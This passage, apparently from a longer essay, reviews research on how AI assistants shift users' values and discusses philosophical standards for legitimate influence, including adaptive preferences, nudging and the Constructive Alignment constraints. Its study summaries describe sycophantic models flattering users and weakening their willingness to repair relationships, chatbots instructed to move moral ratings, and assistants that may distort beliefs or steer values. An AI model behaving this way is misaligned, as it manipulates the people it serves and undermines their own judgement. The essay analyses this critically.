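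*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that it claims changed people's values. In it, 53 people recruited through the University of Hong Kong rated how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work. They then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot instructed to lower high ratings and raise low ones. The high ratings it tried to lower fell from about 7.5 to 7.0, and were 6.8 two weeks later. Among the 26 people who had given some acts low ratings, those ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and were 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings of acts that people had not discussed with the chatbot showed no such change.

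The effect lasted two weeks, which is a long time after a short chat, though the sample is small. But Teng and colleagues measured judgements of particular acts rather than values. Someone who becomes more lenient about the manager may value fairness as much as ever but have accepted an excuse for this one promotion. Participants' views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers changed much less consistently, which would be odd if the conversations had altered a value behind both judgements.

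### Training that rewards approval

An assistant whose training rewards approval can change people without being instructed to persuade them. Carroll and colleagues' proof shows only that an objective can give an assistant an incentive to change a user. To establish that this happens in practice, researchers would have to show that the answers people rate highly also change them, that training on those ratings makes models give such answers more often, and that the changes affect what people care about and last.

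Research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users or flatter them too much, provides good evidence for the first step. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that, when giving advice, 11 models endorsed what the user had done about 50% more often than people did. When an online forum had voted that a poster was in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

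The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real quarrel of their own with either a sycophantic model or one that was more likely to disagree. After eight rounds, those who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point higher than the others did on a seven-point scale of how right they were. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They rated the model's answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. An earlier experiment, in which 804 people read about somebody else's quarrel, showed the same pattern, with larger effects on how people judged the quarrel.

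Cheng and colleagues had no comparison group that talked to neither model, so their results don't show how much of the difference came from flattery making people more self-righteous and how much came from the franker model making them less so. They also asked people straight after the chat what they intended to do, and didn't record whether anyone apologised. And a judgment about one quarrel isn't a value. If Nadia's assistant took her side in every disagreement with her neighbours for a year, she might come to care less about getting on with them, but nobody has tested this.

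The evidence that ratings push models in this direction is weaker. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that Claude might distort the user's picture of reality, or that the user hands over moral judgements or personal decisions. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average. Approval was below average where there were signs, often stated regret, that users had already acted against their own values.

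Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model, which affects training more directly than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings do. They wrote 360 prompts to elicit disempowering answers from Claude, generated 32 answers to each, and checked which ones the reward model scored highest. Choosing those answers barely changed the share that were disempowering. The test therefore gives little evidence that this reward model was steering users, but it also suggests that the reward model did little to prevent disempowering answers. The prompts were artificial, and a different company's reward model might behave differently.

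### Defaults and framing

Even an assistant that gains nothing by changing a user's values has to choose which consideration to raise first. If a user asks what to think about before signing a lease, the assistant might begin with the rent, how she spends her Saturdays, or what she wants to be doing at sixty. An experiment can test whether a model's habits in making this choice steer people by comparing the effects of a conversation with those of a plain list of the same considerations. Evidence of steering would be a shift in values whose direction depends on the model rather than on the views each person started with.

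In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) started with 700,000 Claude conversations from a week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for judgement and not only facts. Another Claude model then labelled the values that the user and Claude each expressed, and how Claude responded to the user's values.

| Claude's response to the user's values | Share of all 308,210 conversations | Share of those with a value to respond to |
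|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% | 44% |
| Mild support | 14.5% | 23% |
| Neutral acknowledgement | 9.6% | 15% |
| Reframing | 6.6% | 10% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% | 4% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% | 5% |

Claude supported the user's values about eight times as often as it resisted them. Strong resistance mostly met requests for harmful or prohibited material, so it is weak evidence of how Claude treats ordinary life choices. Reframing, where Claude accepted the user's concern but offered another way of looking at it, was most typical of conversations about mental health and relationships. People's values may be unsettled on those subjects, so a model's habits could matter more there than reframing's 6.6% share suggests.

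Frequent support could also strengthen whichever value a user mentions. In about a fifth of the supportive exchanges where the user expressed a value, Claude expressed the same one. But Huang and colleagues didn't record who expressed it first, and they didn't follow users to see whether anyone's values changed. They studied Claude models from early 2025 and used another Claude model to judge which values were expressed.

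*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) comes closest to testing values directly. Two hundred American adults read a dilemma from someone seeking advice, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner wanted to stay. Three quarters discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any value. The other quarter read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. Everyone then wrote advice and filled in part of a standard questionnaire about their own values. They did the same without AI for one dilemma before this one and one after it.

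The researchers combined the answers into a score for personal focus:

$$F = \frac{4\,O + 3\,E}{7} - \frac{5\,C + 5\,T}{10}$$

$O$ is openness to change, $E$ is self-enhancement (mainly achievement and power), $C$ is conservation (mainly security and tradition) and $T$ is concern for others and the wider world. Each is measured against the person's own average answer, and the numbers are how many questions each score is based on. Compared with reading the summary, talking to a model raised $F$ by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a questionnaire with six-point answers. Nearly all of this came from self-enhancement, as people gave achievement and power more weight but didn't report caring much less about others.

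By the next dilemma the difference had almost disappeared, so the conversations probably changed which values people were thinking about, not what they valued in general. That could still matter if someone makes a lasting decision, such as signing a lease, before the shift fades. The conversations also took a few minutes longer than the reading, and the study didn't include conversations with a human, so some of the shift might come from talking a problem through with anyone. Even so, Rahman and colleagues found that all three companies' models moved people in nearly the same direction. How much people liked or trusted the model didn't predict how far they moved, so users may not be able to judge an assistant's influence from their impression of it.

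### Attachment and deference

A user who grows attached to an assistant may want more of its company, and one who treats it as an authority may let it decide what matters. Either change could make the first two kinds of steering more effective. To show this, a trial would have to randomly assign people to different assistants, follow them for months, and find that those who became more attached or deferential also moved further towards their assistant's values. Existing trials cover only the early part of that process.

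*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI model for a few minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. People with warm versions also reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended and 6 points more desire for AI companionship in future, but their emotional and social health was no better.

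On average, then, people kept wanting something they enjoyed less over time. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person showed this pattern. A wish for AI companionship is a preference about how to live, so it is closer to a value than an opinion on basic income is. The model's design determined the direction of that preference. But Kirk and colleagues measured intentions and didn't test whether attached users came to share the model's judgements about anything else. Their results also matter for training, because ratings from a first conversation would overstate how much people will like a warm model a month later.

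Other trials suggest that familiarity may matter more than how much the assistant knows about the user. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a model for relationship advice on five consecutive days. For some, the model had a memory of earlier conversations or a profile of the user, and for others it had neither. How close people felt to the model, and how competent they thought it was, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. Akbulut and colleagues also cite evidence that people don't defer blindly, since few adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly.

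Research on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, is mixed. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and followed up 439 of them about a year later. It links sustained companionship with a chatbot to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being, but users chose how much to chat and nearly two thirds dropped out. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 183 people either talked to a companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found that, over five weeks, active users became more attached to a chatbot but not more dependent on it.

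The main evidence on deference is the second part of Sharma and colleagues' study, which covered 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe disempowerment potential was rare. The most common severe kind, a risk of distorting the user's beliefs about reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment. Users who handed moral judgements to Claude typically asked for a verdict, such as whether they had been wrong or whether a partner was manipulative, and rarely disagreed with the answer. Signs of actual harm were more common when users were attached to Claude or treated it as an authority.

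Sharma and colleagues found no case in this sample where Claude had demonstrably led a user to a value judgement that wasn't authentically hers. But they could detect such a case only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. A user whose values had changed would now agree with the assistant and have no reason to complain. One would therefore expect no complaints whether steering is very rare or very successful.

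### Whether the effects are too small to matter

A sceptic can make a good case from these studies that assistants have little lasting effect on what users value. Eight weeks of covert argument changed opinions about as much as campaign advertisements change opinions of a candidate. Most of the effect of an open argument had gone within a year, and the shift in values that Rahman and colleagues found had almost disappeared by the next task. People have also always influenced one another. A debater can move someone by 8 points in an evening, newspapers choose what to put first, and friends flatter. A neighbour's question led Nadia to teaching, and no experiment has found a chatbot conversation that changed anyone's life as much.

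The usual reply is that an assistant has the same small effect on a great many people. Suppose a million people each have a friend who moves their opinion by 5 points, half of them in one direction and half in the other, at random. Most of this cancels out, and the average opinion typically moves by only about

$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}} = 0.005 \text{ points}$$

If one assistant moves all million people by 1 point in the same direction, the average moves by 1 point, which is 200 times as much. This would matter in a close election. It might also matter for values, if models from different companies lean in the same direction, as they did in Rahman's experiment.

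The reply has limits. Friends read the same newspapers, so their influence doesn't cancel out as neatly as in the calculation, and broadcasters reached millions of people with the same message long before chatbots did. People can also move in the same direction without becoming alike, and Rahman and colleagues found no sign that people's values were converging on a single ranking. More importantly, if Nadia's assistant moves her by 1 point and also moves a million others, the combined effect matters to society, but the effect on her is still 1 point.

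For an individual, it matters more whether small effects add up and whether a few users experience large effects that are lost in the average. In the basic-income experiment, weekly surveys showed no build-up over eight weeks, but in Kirk's trial, sadness at parting grew with use. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if Claude's rate applied to a service with 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort someone's beliefs. A few users might be badly misled even though most would be unaffected.

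None of these experiments studied an assistant like Nadia's, which acts for its user and can influence her through what it arranges. Brief mentions of basic income had small effects, but these are weak evidence for or against that kind of influence. A better test would recruit people starting year-long projects, giving some of them assistants with different default emphases and others a human adviser. Researchers would then take the assistants away and see what people chose when the choice required giving something up.

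## When influence on a person's values is legitimate

A trial like that could show that assistants change what their users value, but not whether anything is wrong with the change. Teachers, friends and novels change people's values too, and people are often grateful to them. In *The Value Change Problem*, a series of essays from 2023, the researcher Nora Ammann argues that human values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems increasingly affect how people's values change. An AI system should therefore avoid both causing illegitimate changes and blocking legitimate ones. An assistant that tried to keep its user's values exactly as they were would fail the second demand.

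*Premise one* (Ammann, 2023) describes three ways values change. A woman who gives up meat because she has come to care about animals has replaced one value with another. A man who has always valued courage and now values compassion as well has added one. Someone who used to think honesty meant not saying false things, and now thinks it also rules out other kinds of deception, has refined an existing value. In each case, the change is genuine only if it could have gone differently. A child who hates all violence may grow up to be a pacifist or may decide that only a strong state can keep violence down, and the early feeling doesn't determine which.

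Her most general argument is that nobody starts life knowing everything the world contains, so people keep meeting situations they have no attitude towards and have to form one. This argument is weaker than it seems, because people can often apply an old value to a new situation, as someone who cares about honesty does when she first hears of faked videos. The example of the child who hates violence is better evidence, since either adult view could reasonably develop from the same feeling.

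Ammann borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it concerns how a government gets and uses its power, not whether its decisions are good. She likewise judges a change of values by how it came about. In her example, a man comes to love jazz by going to concerts and listening until it stops boring him. A woman comes to love it because she joined a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Both end up with the same harmless value, so the difference in legitimacy must come from the process. Ammann's criterion is how far the person directed the change and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. She offers this only as a starting point, and finds it inconclusive for someone who becomes a jazz enthusiast through a video platform's recommendations.

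### Four cases and six standards

Four invented cases show how hard it is to draw the line.

- Owen, who is fifteen, takes piano lessons so that he can play pop songs at parties. His teacher teaches him the songs and adds some Bach, which he finds dull. Two years later he loves Bach and rarely goes to parties.
- Priya sees a therapist because she is exhausted. She believes that a good daughter never says no to her family. The therapist keeps asking what would happen if she did, and after a year she cares more about her own work and goes home less often.
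- Mark goes to a free meditation weekend run by a cult. Its members praise him, keep him short of sleep and tell him that his old friends wish him harm. A year later he has left his job and lives for the leader's approval.
- Leila installs a video app to relax for ten minutes before bed. The feed learns what keeps her watching. Within a year she watches for three hours a night, finds novels unbearably slow and no longer minds.

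All four are content with how they have changed, though they would have disliked the idea beforehand. Most people would say that the teacher and the therapist acted well, and that the cult and the app's maker did not. The table lists six standards that might distinguish the cases and shows which ones each case meets.

| Standard | Teacher | Therapist | Cult | Feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier self would approve of the result | No | No | No | No |
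| The later self approves of the result | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The person stays close to a baseline | No | No | No | Depends on the baseline |
| The person's beliefs stay accurate | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The person can question the influence and refuse it | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| The person's options stay open | Mostly | Mostly | No | In theory |

### Approval before and after

The earlier self is a poor judge of the change because it judges by the values that are about to change. This is a problem even for people who are trying to change. Callard (2018) describes the dilemma in *The Problem of Self-Creation*. If someone's new values follow from her old ones, she is only working out what she already cared about. If they don't, the change seems not to be her own doing. Callard answers that the values a person is working towards can guide her before she fully has them, so her old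 values needn't already support the new ones. This helps with someone who aspires to love Bach, but Owen only wanted to play at parties.

A better test is whether the earlier self would have accepted the way they were changed, rather than the result. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, argue that researchers should study people's preferences about how their preferences change, and separate permissible change from manipulation. Owen might have laughed at the idea of loving Bach but still have agreed that a good teacher may alter a pupil's taste. Mark would not have agreed to being changed through lost sleep and lies about his friends.

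But preferences about how to change can themselves come from a bad influence. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) discusses an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman who was brought up to obey her husband has a strong desire not to wash the dishes, and also a strong desire to be rid of such disobedient desires. An assistant that treated her preferences about her own preferences as decisive would help her suppress the desire that her upbringing had failed to remove.

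Later approval has the advantage of experience. Owen now knows what Bach is like, and at fifteen he didn't. Mark also knows what life in the cult is like, but his approval is one of the things that the cult changed. How much anyone should learn from approval depends on how likely it was in either case:

$$\frac{P(\text{good} \mid \text{approves})}{P(\text{bad} \mid \text{approves})} = \frac{P(\text{approves} \mid \text{good})}{P(\text{approves} \mid \text{bad})} \times \frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}$$

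A "good" or "bad" change here means one that was good or bad for the person who changed. Suppose that 90% of music pupils approve of a change that was good for them and 30% approve of one that was bad. Owen's approval then triples the odds that his change was good. Now suppose that 99% of the members the cult has helped approve of it, as do 95% of those it has harmed. Mark's gratitude then raises the odds that his change was good by only about 4%. A member's regret would be much more informative, because it is five times as likely after a bad change as after a good one. This is why it matters that some people in the conversations Sharma and colleagues studied later regretted sending messages written by Claude, saying things like "it wasn't me".

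Waiting can also make approval more informative. Owen could go a summer without lessons, and Mark could spend two months at his sister's house, sleeping properly and seeing his old friends. If Mark learns how the cult recruited him and still wants to go back, his approval counts for more. But this test can mislead, because some manipulation has lasting effects and some good values fade without support. A man who has given up drinking, for example, may lose his resolve when he stops seeing the friends who helped him.

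### Beliefs, refusal and options

Requiring accurate beliefs rules out the cult's influence on Mark, because it lied to him about his friends, but not the feed's influence on Leila, who can lose her taste for novels without believing anything false. Sharma and colleagues therefore treat false beliefs and inauthentic value judgements as separate harms. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. She has all her facts right, including that the forest matters ecologically, but a conversation with an AI assistant pressures her, without her noticing, to rank economic needs above protecting it, so she is no longer judging by her own values.

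The freedom to question and refuse an influence is the closest match to the criterion in *The Value Change Problem*, and it distinguishes the cases best. If Owen had refused to play any more Bach, his teacher would have had to give him a reason or give up. Mark's group treats his questions as a betrayal. Leila can close the app whenever she likes, but she can't find out from the feed why it chose a video, and months of watching have weakened the habits she would need to stop. Judging whether a person is free to refuse should therefore include checking whether the influence has reduced her ability to do so.

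Still, a change can be legitimate even if the person can't stop it halfway. Suppose a woman who wants to give up drinking checks herself into a locked clinic for a month. By the second week she may be begging to leave, but she chose the clinic knowing this would probably happen. It matters that she understood what she was agreeing to, which Mark did not when he signed up for a free weekend.

Colburn makes a related argument that covert influence undermines a person's autonomy because she hasn't decided on the resulting preference for herself. An influence is covert if she is necessarily unaware of the explanation for her preference. One way to apply this is to ask whether the influence would still work if she understood it. Owen's teacher could explain why he added the Bach without weakening the influence. The cult's praise would stop working if Mark knew that members had orders to give it.

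However, some influences work even on people who know about them. Leila may have read several articles about how feeds hold people's attention and still be unable to stop scrolling. Teng and colleagues cite an experiment in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes on social issues even after a warning about the bias. Openness is worth requiring, but it isn't enough to make an influence legitimate.

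Keeping options open has a similar weakness. Leila's novels are still on her shelf, but she can no longer concentrate on them for long, and an option is open only if the person is able to take it. The standard can also forbid too much. Owen has spent hundreds of hours at the piano that he could have spent on football, and a couple who have a child give up many other lives. The problem in Mark's case is that he didn't understand he was giving up his job and friends, and the cult made it hard to get them back.

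### The constraints in *Constructive Alignment*

Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran's *Constructive Alignment* (2026) turns several of these standards into limits on what an assistant may do. In their model, an assistant affects three things that change together:

$$P(x_{t+1},\ b_{t+1},\ \theta_{t+1} \mid a_t,\ m_t,\ x_t,\ b_t,\ \theta_t)$$

At step $t$, the state of the world is $x_t$, the person's preferences are $\theta_t$ and her beliefs about the world are $b_t$. The AI's action is $a_t$, and $m_t$ is how its designers have set up the interaction. The formula gives the probability of each combination at the next step. For Nadia, $x_t$ includes her savings and $b_t$ includes her estimate of how many new restaurants fail. Booking a supplier visit would be an example of $a_t$, and a rule that every conversation opens with her savings chart would be part of $m_t$.

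Carroll and colleagues' model included both beliefs and preferences in $\theta$. Separating them lets a designer treat an assistant that corrects Nadia's mistake about failure rates differently from one that makes her care less about independence. Kanwal and Tran also divide $\theta_t$ into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity commitments, and abstract values.

The assistant estimates the person's well-being over the whole period and tries to increase it, but may use only plans that meet five constraints.

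- Inner coherence: conflict between the layers of her preferences, added up over time, must stay below a set limit.
- Reflective endorsement: when she looks back at the end, judging by the preferences she has then, she must not be too dissatisfied with how things went.
- Bounded influence: her preferences must stay within set limits of where they would have been under a baseline policy.
- Epistemic integrity: the factual beliefs that feed into her preferences must not, on average, become less accurate. This doesn't cover moral disagreements.
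- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less certain the assistant is about what she wants, the more it must protect her ability to shape her own future.

Bounded influence compares the assistant's policy, $\pi$, with a baseline policy, $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_\theta(t) \leq B, \qquad \Delta_\theta(t) \leq \delta_{\max} \text{ for all } t$$

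$d$ measures the distance between the preferences we would expect her to have under each policy. $B$ limits the total distance over the whole period, and $\delta_{\max}$ limits the distance at any one step. Suppose a number from 0 to 1 represents how much Nadia cares about teaching, and that it would have stayed at 0.2 without the assistant. With the assistant, it rises to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 over three months. The distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 add up to 0.6. The assistant's plan would therefore exceed a $B$ of 0.5 and, in the third month, a $\delta_{\max}$ of 0.25.

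The formula counts the distance from the baseline again at every step, so a change of 0.1 that lasts a year adds 1.2 to the total, while a change of 0.5 that disappears after a month adds 0.5. The rule therefore penalizes the slow, lasting influence of a good teacher more than a brief and violent one, unless the brief change exceeds $\delta_{\max}$. Kanwal and Tran intend $\delta_{\max}$ to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits the distance from the baseline. Someone who moved away from the baseline by 0.05 a month would reach a limit of 0.25 in five months and could then go no further, even though she had moved slowly.

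Comparing expected preferences can also miss an influence. Suppose Nadia would have stayed at 0.5 without the assistant, but the assistant flips a coin to decide whether to push her to 0 or to 1. Her expected preference is still 0.5, so the formula gives an influence of zero. A designer could fix this by measuring the distance from 0.5 to each possible outcome and then averaging those distances.

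The choice of baseline is a deeper difficulty. Kanwal and Tran say that it depends on context, and that for an AI tutor the right comparison may be a human tutor rather than no teaching. Owen changed enormously compared with a boy who had no lessons, but perhaps very little compared with a boy who had another good teacher. The app's maker could likewise argue that Leila would otherwise have installed a rival app that would have changed her just as much. Anyone who rejects that comparison but accepts Owen's must already think that good teaching is an acceptable influence and an addictive feed isn't.

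The other constraints also give mixed results. Priya's therapist made her more conflicted for months, because her wish to please her family began to clash with wishes she had ignored. An assistant with a strict limit on inner conflict would have changed the subject. Mark has hardly any inner conflict, because he now decides everything by whether the leader approves, and he endorses the result. The cult therefore passes both inner coherence and reflective endorsement, but it fails epistemic integrity and almost certainly bounded influence. Requiring all five constraints stops more bad influence than requiring any one of them, but it also stops good influence that fails even one.

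Empowerment seems well suited to Nadia's case, where the assistant doesn't know whether she wants the restaurant or the lessons. Researchers often measure empowerment by how much a person's actions determine what happens next. Someone who can reliably bring about any of eight futures has three bits of empowerment, and loses one bit if four of those futures become unreachable. But the count is the same whether the futures are eight careers or eight brands of toothpaste. Kanwal and Tran add that the measure should include the person's ability to revise her beliefs and preferences, which would also count against Leila's feed.

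They don't specify how to divide preferences into layers, how to measure conflict, dissatisfaction, distance and factual error, where to set the limits, or which baseline to use. They acknowledge that these choices reflect commitments about what is good, and that their five constraints are only one possible set. They also propose stricter requirements for assistants with more influence, so a program that books train tickets would need little of this. The framework is useful because it requires designers to state their choices, but designers can't use it to determine whether Priya's year of inner conflict was worth it.

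*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) leaves a similar gap. It proposes assistants that record a user's values in a form she can inspect and dispute, and that pursue her short-term goals without undermining the other things she cares about. Such assistants would also have to distinguish legitimate support from manipulative persuasion, but the paper says making this work reliably will take significant research.

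### When existing values reflect harm

A baseline of no intervention assumes that a person's values would develop acceptably if the assistant did not intervene. Kanwal and Tran admit that this assumption fails where those values already reflect harm, such as discrimination, addiction or violence. Philosophers have studied a version of this problem as adaptive preferences, which are wants that people have adjusted to what they think they can get.

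The usual example comes from *Sour grapes* (Elster, 2016), a chapter of a book first published in 1983. A fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. If satisfying wants were all that mattered, keeping the grapes from him would do no harm, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he was sure he couldn't have them, so his lack of interest can't justify keeping them from him.

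LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, by Ingrid Robeyns, describes Tania Burchardt's analysis of a long-running survey of people born in Britain in 1970. Among sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, past deprivation and inequality strongly influenced whether they chose to. Suppose one of them had told an AI assistant that school wasn't for people like her and that she wanted a job. An assistant that served her stated goal, or that tried not to influence her values, would have helped her leave school.

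It is less clear what makes an adaptive preference bad. *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (Dorsey, 2018) argues that if such preferences are a problem, it can't be because they are adaptive. That seems right. A man who loses his sight and comes to love the radio has adjusted his wants to what he can have, and that doesn't need correcting. Colburn thinks the problem is covert adjustment, and that someone who knowingly learns to want what she can have may be more autonomous for it. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (Bruckner, 2009) makes the related argument that many of these preferences are fully rational, and separates the good from the bad by the person's own appraisal of them.

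However, the sixteen-year-old may appraise her preference and keep it because she has never met anyone who stayed at school. Serene Khader addresses this with an objective standard. She calls a preference adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions bad for her flourishing, and would probably not have formed in better ones. This definition lets an assistant question what the girl says she wants, but only if the assistant has some view of what basic flourishing is.

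Such a view makes mistakes easy. According to LibreTexts, Khader warns that outsiders may mistake a lack of money for a state of mind, misread a sensible trade-off, or fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture. The girl's family might need her wages, for example. The researcher David Clark found only limited evidence that adaptation is as common as some theorists suppose. Khader recommends talking with the people concerned before deciding that anything is wrong, and then looking for a way forward together. An assistant could ask the girl what she would do if money were no problem, tell her about a grant she didn't know existed, and then accept her answer.

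The same approach would help Nadia if she had lost interest in the restaurant the week after a bank refused her a loan. Her assistant could ask whether she would want the restaurant again if another bank lent her the money. If she would, the refusal may have changed what she let herself want. If she wouldn't, she may really have come to prefer teaching, although people are not always right about what they would want in other circumstances.

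### Whether every presentation is a nudge

An assistant that asks Nadia about another loan has already influenced her by choosing that question over others. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes this argument more generally in *The Ethics of Influence* (2016), a defence of nudges. An employer, for example, can enrol staff in a pension plan unless they opt out, leave them out unless they opt in, or make everyone choose. The first two options favour the default. The third takes up people's time, and the order of the choices may still affect their answers. Sunstein argues that it is pointless to wish nudges away because every choice has to be presented in some way. He says officials should instead be open about nudges, avoid manipulation and not use them for illicit ends. Kanwal and Tran agree that systems that structure interaction are never neutral.

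Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, replies that framing effects are neither as common nor as strong as popular books suggest. Experienced traders, for example, are less prone to overvalue things they already own. Koralus also cites a 2022 paper that, after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, found no evidence that nudging works. And even if options must always be arranged in some way, it doesn't follow that anyone has to design the arrangement. The streets of many old cities, for instance, grew up gradually without a planner.

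The comparison with old cities works better against governments than against AI assistants. A government can leave many choices alone, but a company has trained the assistant that chooses whether to tell Nadia about the rent or her Saturdays first. In the advice experiment with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, talking to the models briefly shifted people's stated values even though the models were instructed not to promote any. So Sunstein is probably right that an assistant can't avoid influencing its user, but that doesn't mean it has to steer the user toward a particular choice. Similarly, a teacher has to put exam questions in some order but doesn't have to pick an order that will make a particular pupil fail.

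Koralus is more persuasive on what would happen if assistants did steer people toward particular choices. Sunstein suggests that AI could fit nudges to each person, so that a warning about sugar reaches only those it would help. But if everyone sees different warnings, people have no shared experience to discuss or object to, and holding anyone accountable becomes harder. Every nudge also relies on a model of how the world works. People who make most of their decisions through an assistant with that model built in will have fewer chances to discover that it is wrong.

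As an alternative, Koralus proposes assistants that help people inquire, on the model of a good philosophy tutor. Such a tutor makes sure that students face the main questions about a subject and can answer them, without trying to win them over to a view. Koralus calls the aim erotetic equilibrium, from the Greek word for questioning. A person's judgement is in equilibrium if it would stay the same whichever of the relevant questions she considered. In one example, a man in a hurry usually orders fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and would choose the same if he thought about it for an hour. A banner showing the most popular dishes makes him afraid of missing out, and he orders something else. The banner was accurate and left all his options open, but he wouldn't stick with his new choice if he thought it over.

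This standard explains what is wrong with some influences that the other standards miss. It may even explain what is wrong with Leila's feed, if she would reject her new habits after thinking seriously about how she spends her evenings. It also explains how a person can own a view that someone else prompted, as Priya does when she reaches hers by answering her therapist's questions. Koralus adds that such an assistant would need to be strictly private, secure against tampering and controlled by its user, because it could affect her views on almost anything.

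The tutor still has to choose the questions. Koralus accepts that a tutor's own views guide that choice, that a manipulator can ask questions too, and that nobody can finally settle which questions are relevant. The proposal largely leaves the choice to truth-seeking communities, whose sets of questions the user can adopt. But a cult will also describe itself as such a community, and Mark could have ready answers to every question it thinks worth asking. The assistant would have to ask him questions from outside the group, so its designers would have to decide which groups' members should be asked outside questions.

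Questions are also a poor substitute for experience. Nadia's judgement in January could have been in equilibrium, since nobody would have thought to ask her about teaching, and it would still have changed by June. A Deweyan would therefore want the assistant to help her try things as well as think about them. Koralus describes a better aim for an assistant's influence, though without showing how an assistant can be neutral. We can test whether an assistant meets this aim, since its users should often end up disagreeing with one another, and with the assistant, about how to live.

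### Using the standards together

Three of the standards are worth treating as requirements for an assistant. The assistant should not mislead the user, either by lying or by presenting only the facts that favour one side. The user should be able to question and refuse the assistant's influence, and that influence should not weaken her ability to do so. The assistant should also not close off important options before she understands what she is giving up. These requirements rule out the cult's influence and allow the teacher's and the therapist's, and applying them does not require deciding whether Bach is better than pop or work is better than family.

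A large change from a person's baseline values over two years is a reason to look at how it happened, but a rule against such changes would forbid most good education. The person's approval of the change is also only evidence that it was legitimate. Approval counts for more when the person has spent time away from the influence and knows how it worked, and regret usually deserves more attention than satisfaction. Leila's approval or regret could settle what the three requirements leave unclear. If she went without the app for a month, found that she could enjoy novels again and was relieved, that would be good evidence that the feed had changed her in a way she had reason to reject.

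None of the six standards directly addresses why the influence favors one direction over another. Suppose that in March Nadia's assistant had noticed how much she enjoyed explaining her recipes, and had suggested that she give a lesson. The suggestion was honest, she could easily have said no, and one lesson would not have closed off any other options. Suppose instead that the assistant made the same suggestion because its maker earns a commission from cookery schools. The three requirements might allow this too, provided the assistant told her about the commission. But it would have made the suggestion whether or not she enjoyed explaining her recipes, and over a year, many such suggestions could add up to steering. It therefore helps to ask whether the assistant would have said the same if its maker had nothing to gain.

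Someone still has to judge whether a person is able to refuse, which is hard with a fifteen-year-old, an addict or a user who trusts her assistant completely. Someone also has to choose the baseline, decide which questions are worth raising, and judge when deprivation has shaped a want enough to justify raising them uninvited. People disagree about all of this, and a company that builds its own answers into a model decides for millions of users at once. Users should therefore be able to see and dispute these judgements, though the sixteen-year-old who wants to leave school may be among the least likely to do so.

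## Telling a change of mind from a lapse

Before we can judge whether a change in Nadia's values was legitimate, we have to know that they changed. If she misses three supplier calls and then says she has lost interest in restaurants, she may have changed her mind, or she may be making an excuse for avoiding the phone. Alice's request for fast food raised the same doubt. The philosopher Benjamin Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls this the Anchoring Problem. An AI adviser "chases the horizon" if it adopts whatever values its user now professes, and if it always does this, it will go along with excuses and whims. It "drops anchor" if it holds her to the values she started with, which will obstruct real change if it always does so.

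Only personalised advisers face the problem of telling a change of mind from a lapse. A chatbot built to give Calvinist or utilitarian advice would always give the same advice, whatever happened to its user. Lang prefers personalised advisers partly for that reason, and partly because few people live by a single theory. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed training such advisers on information by or about a person, to account for how her moral views change.

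### Two models of one user

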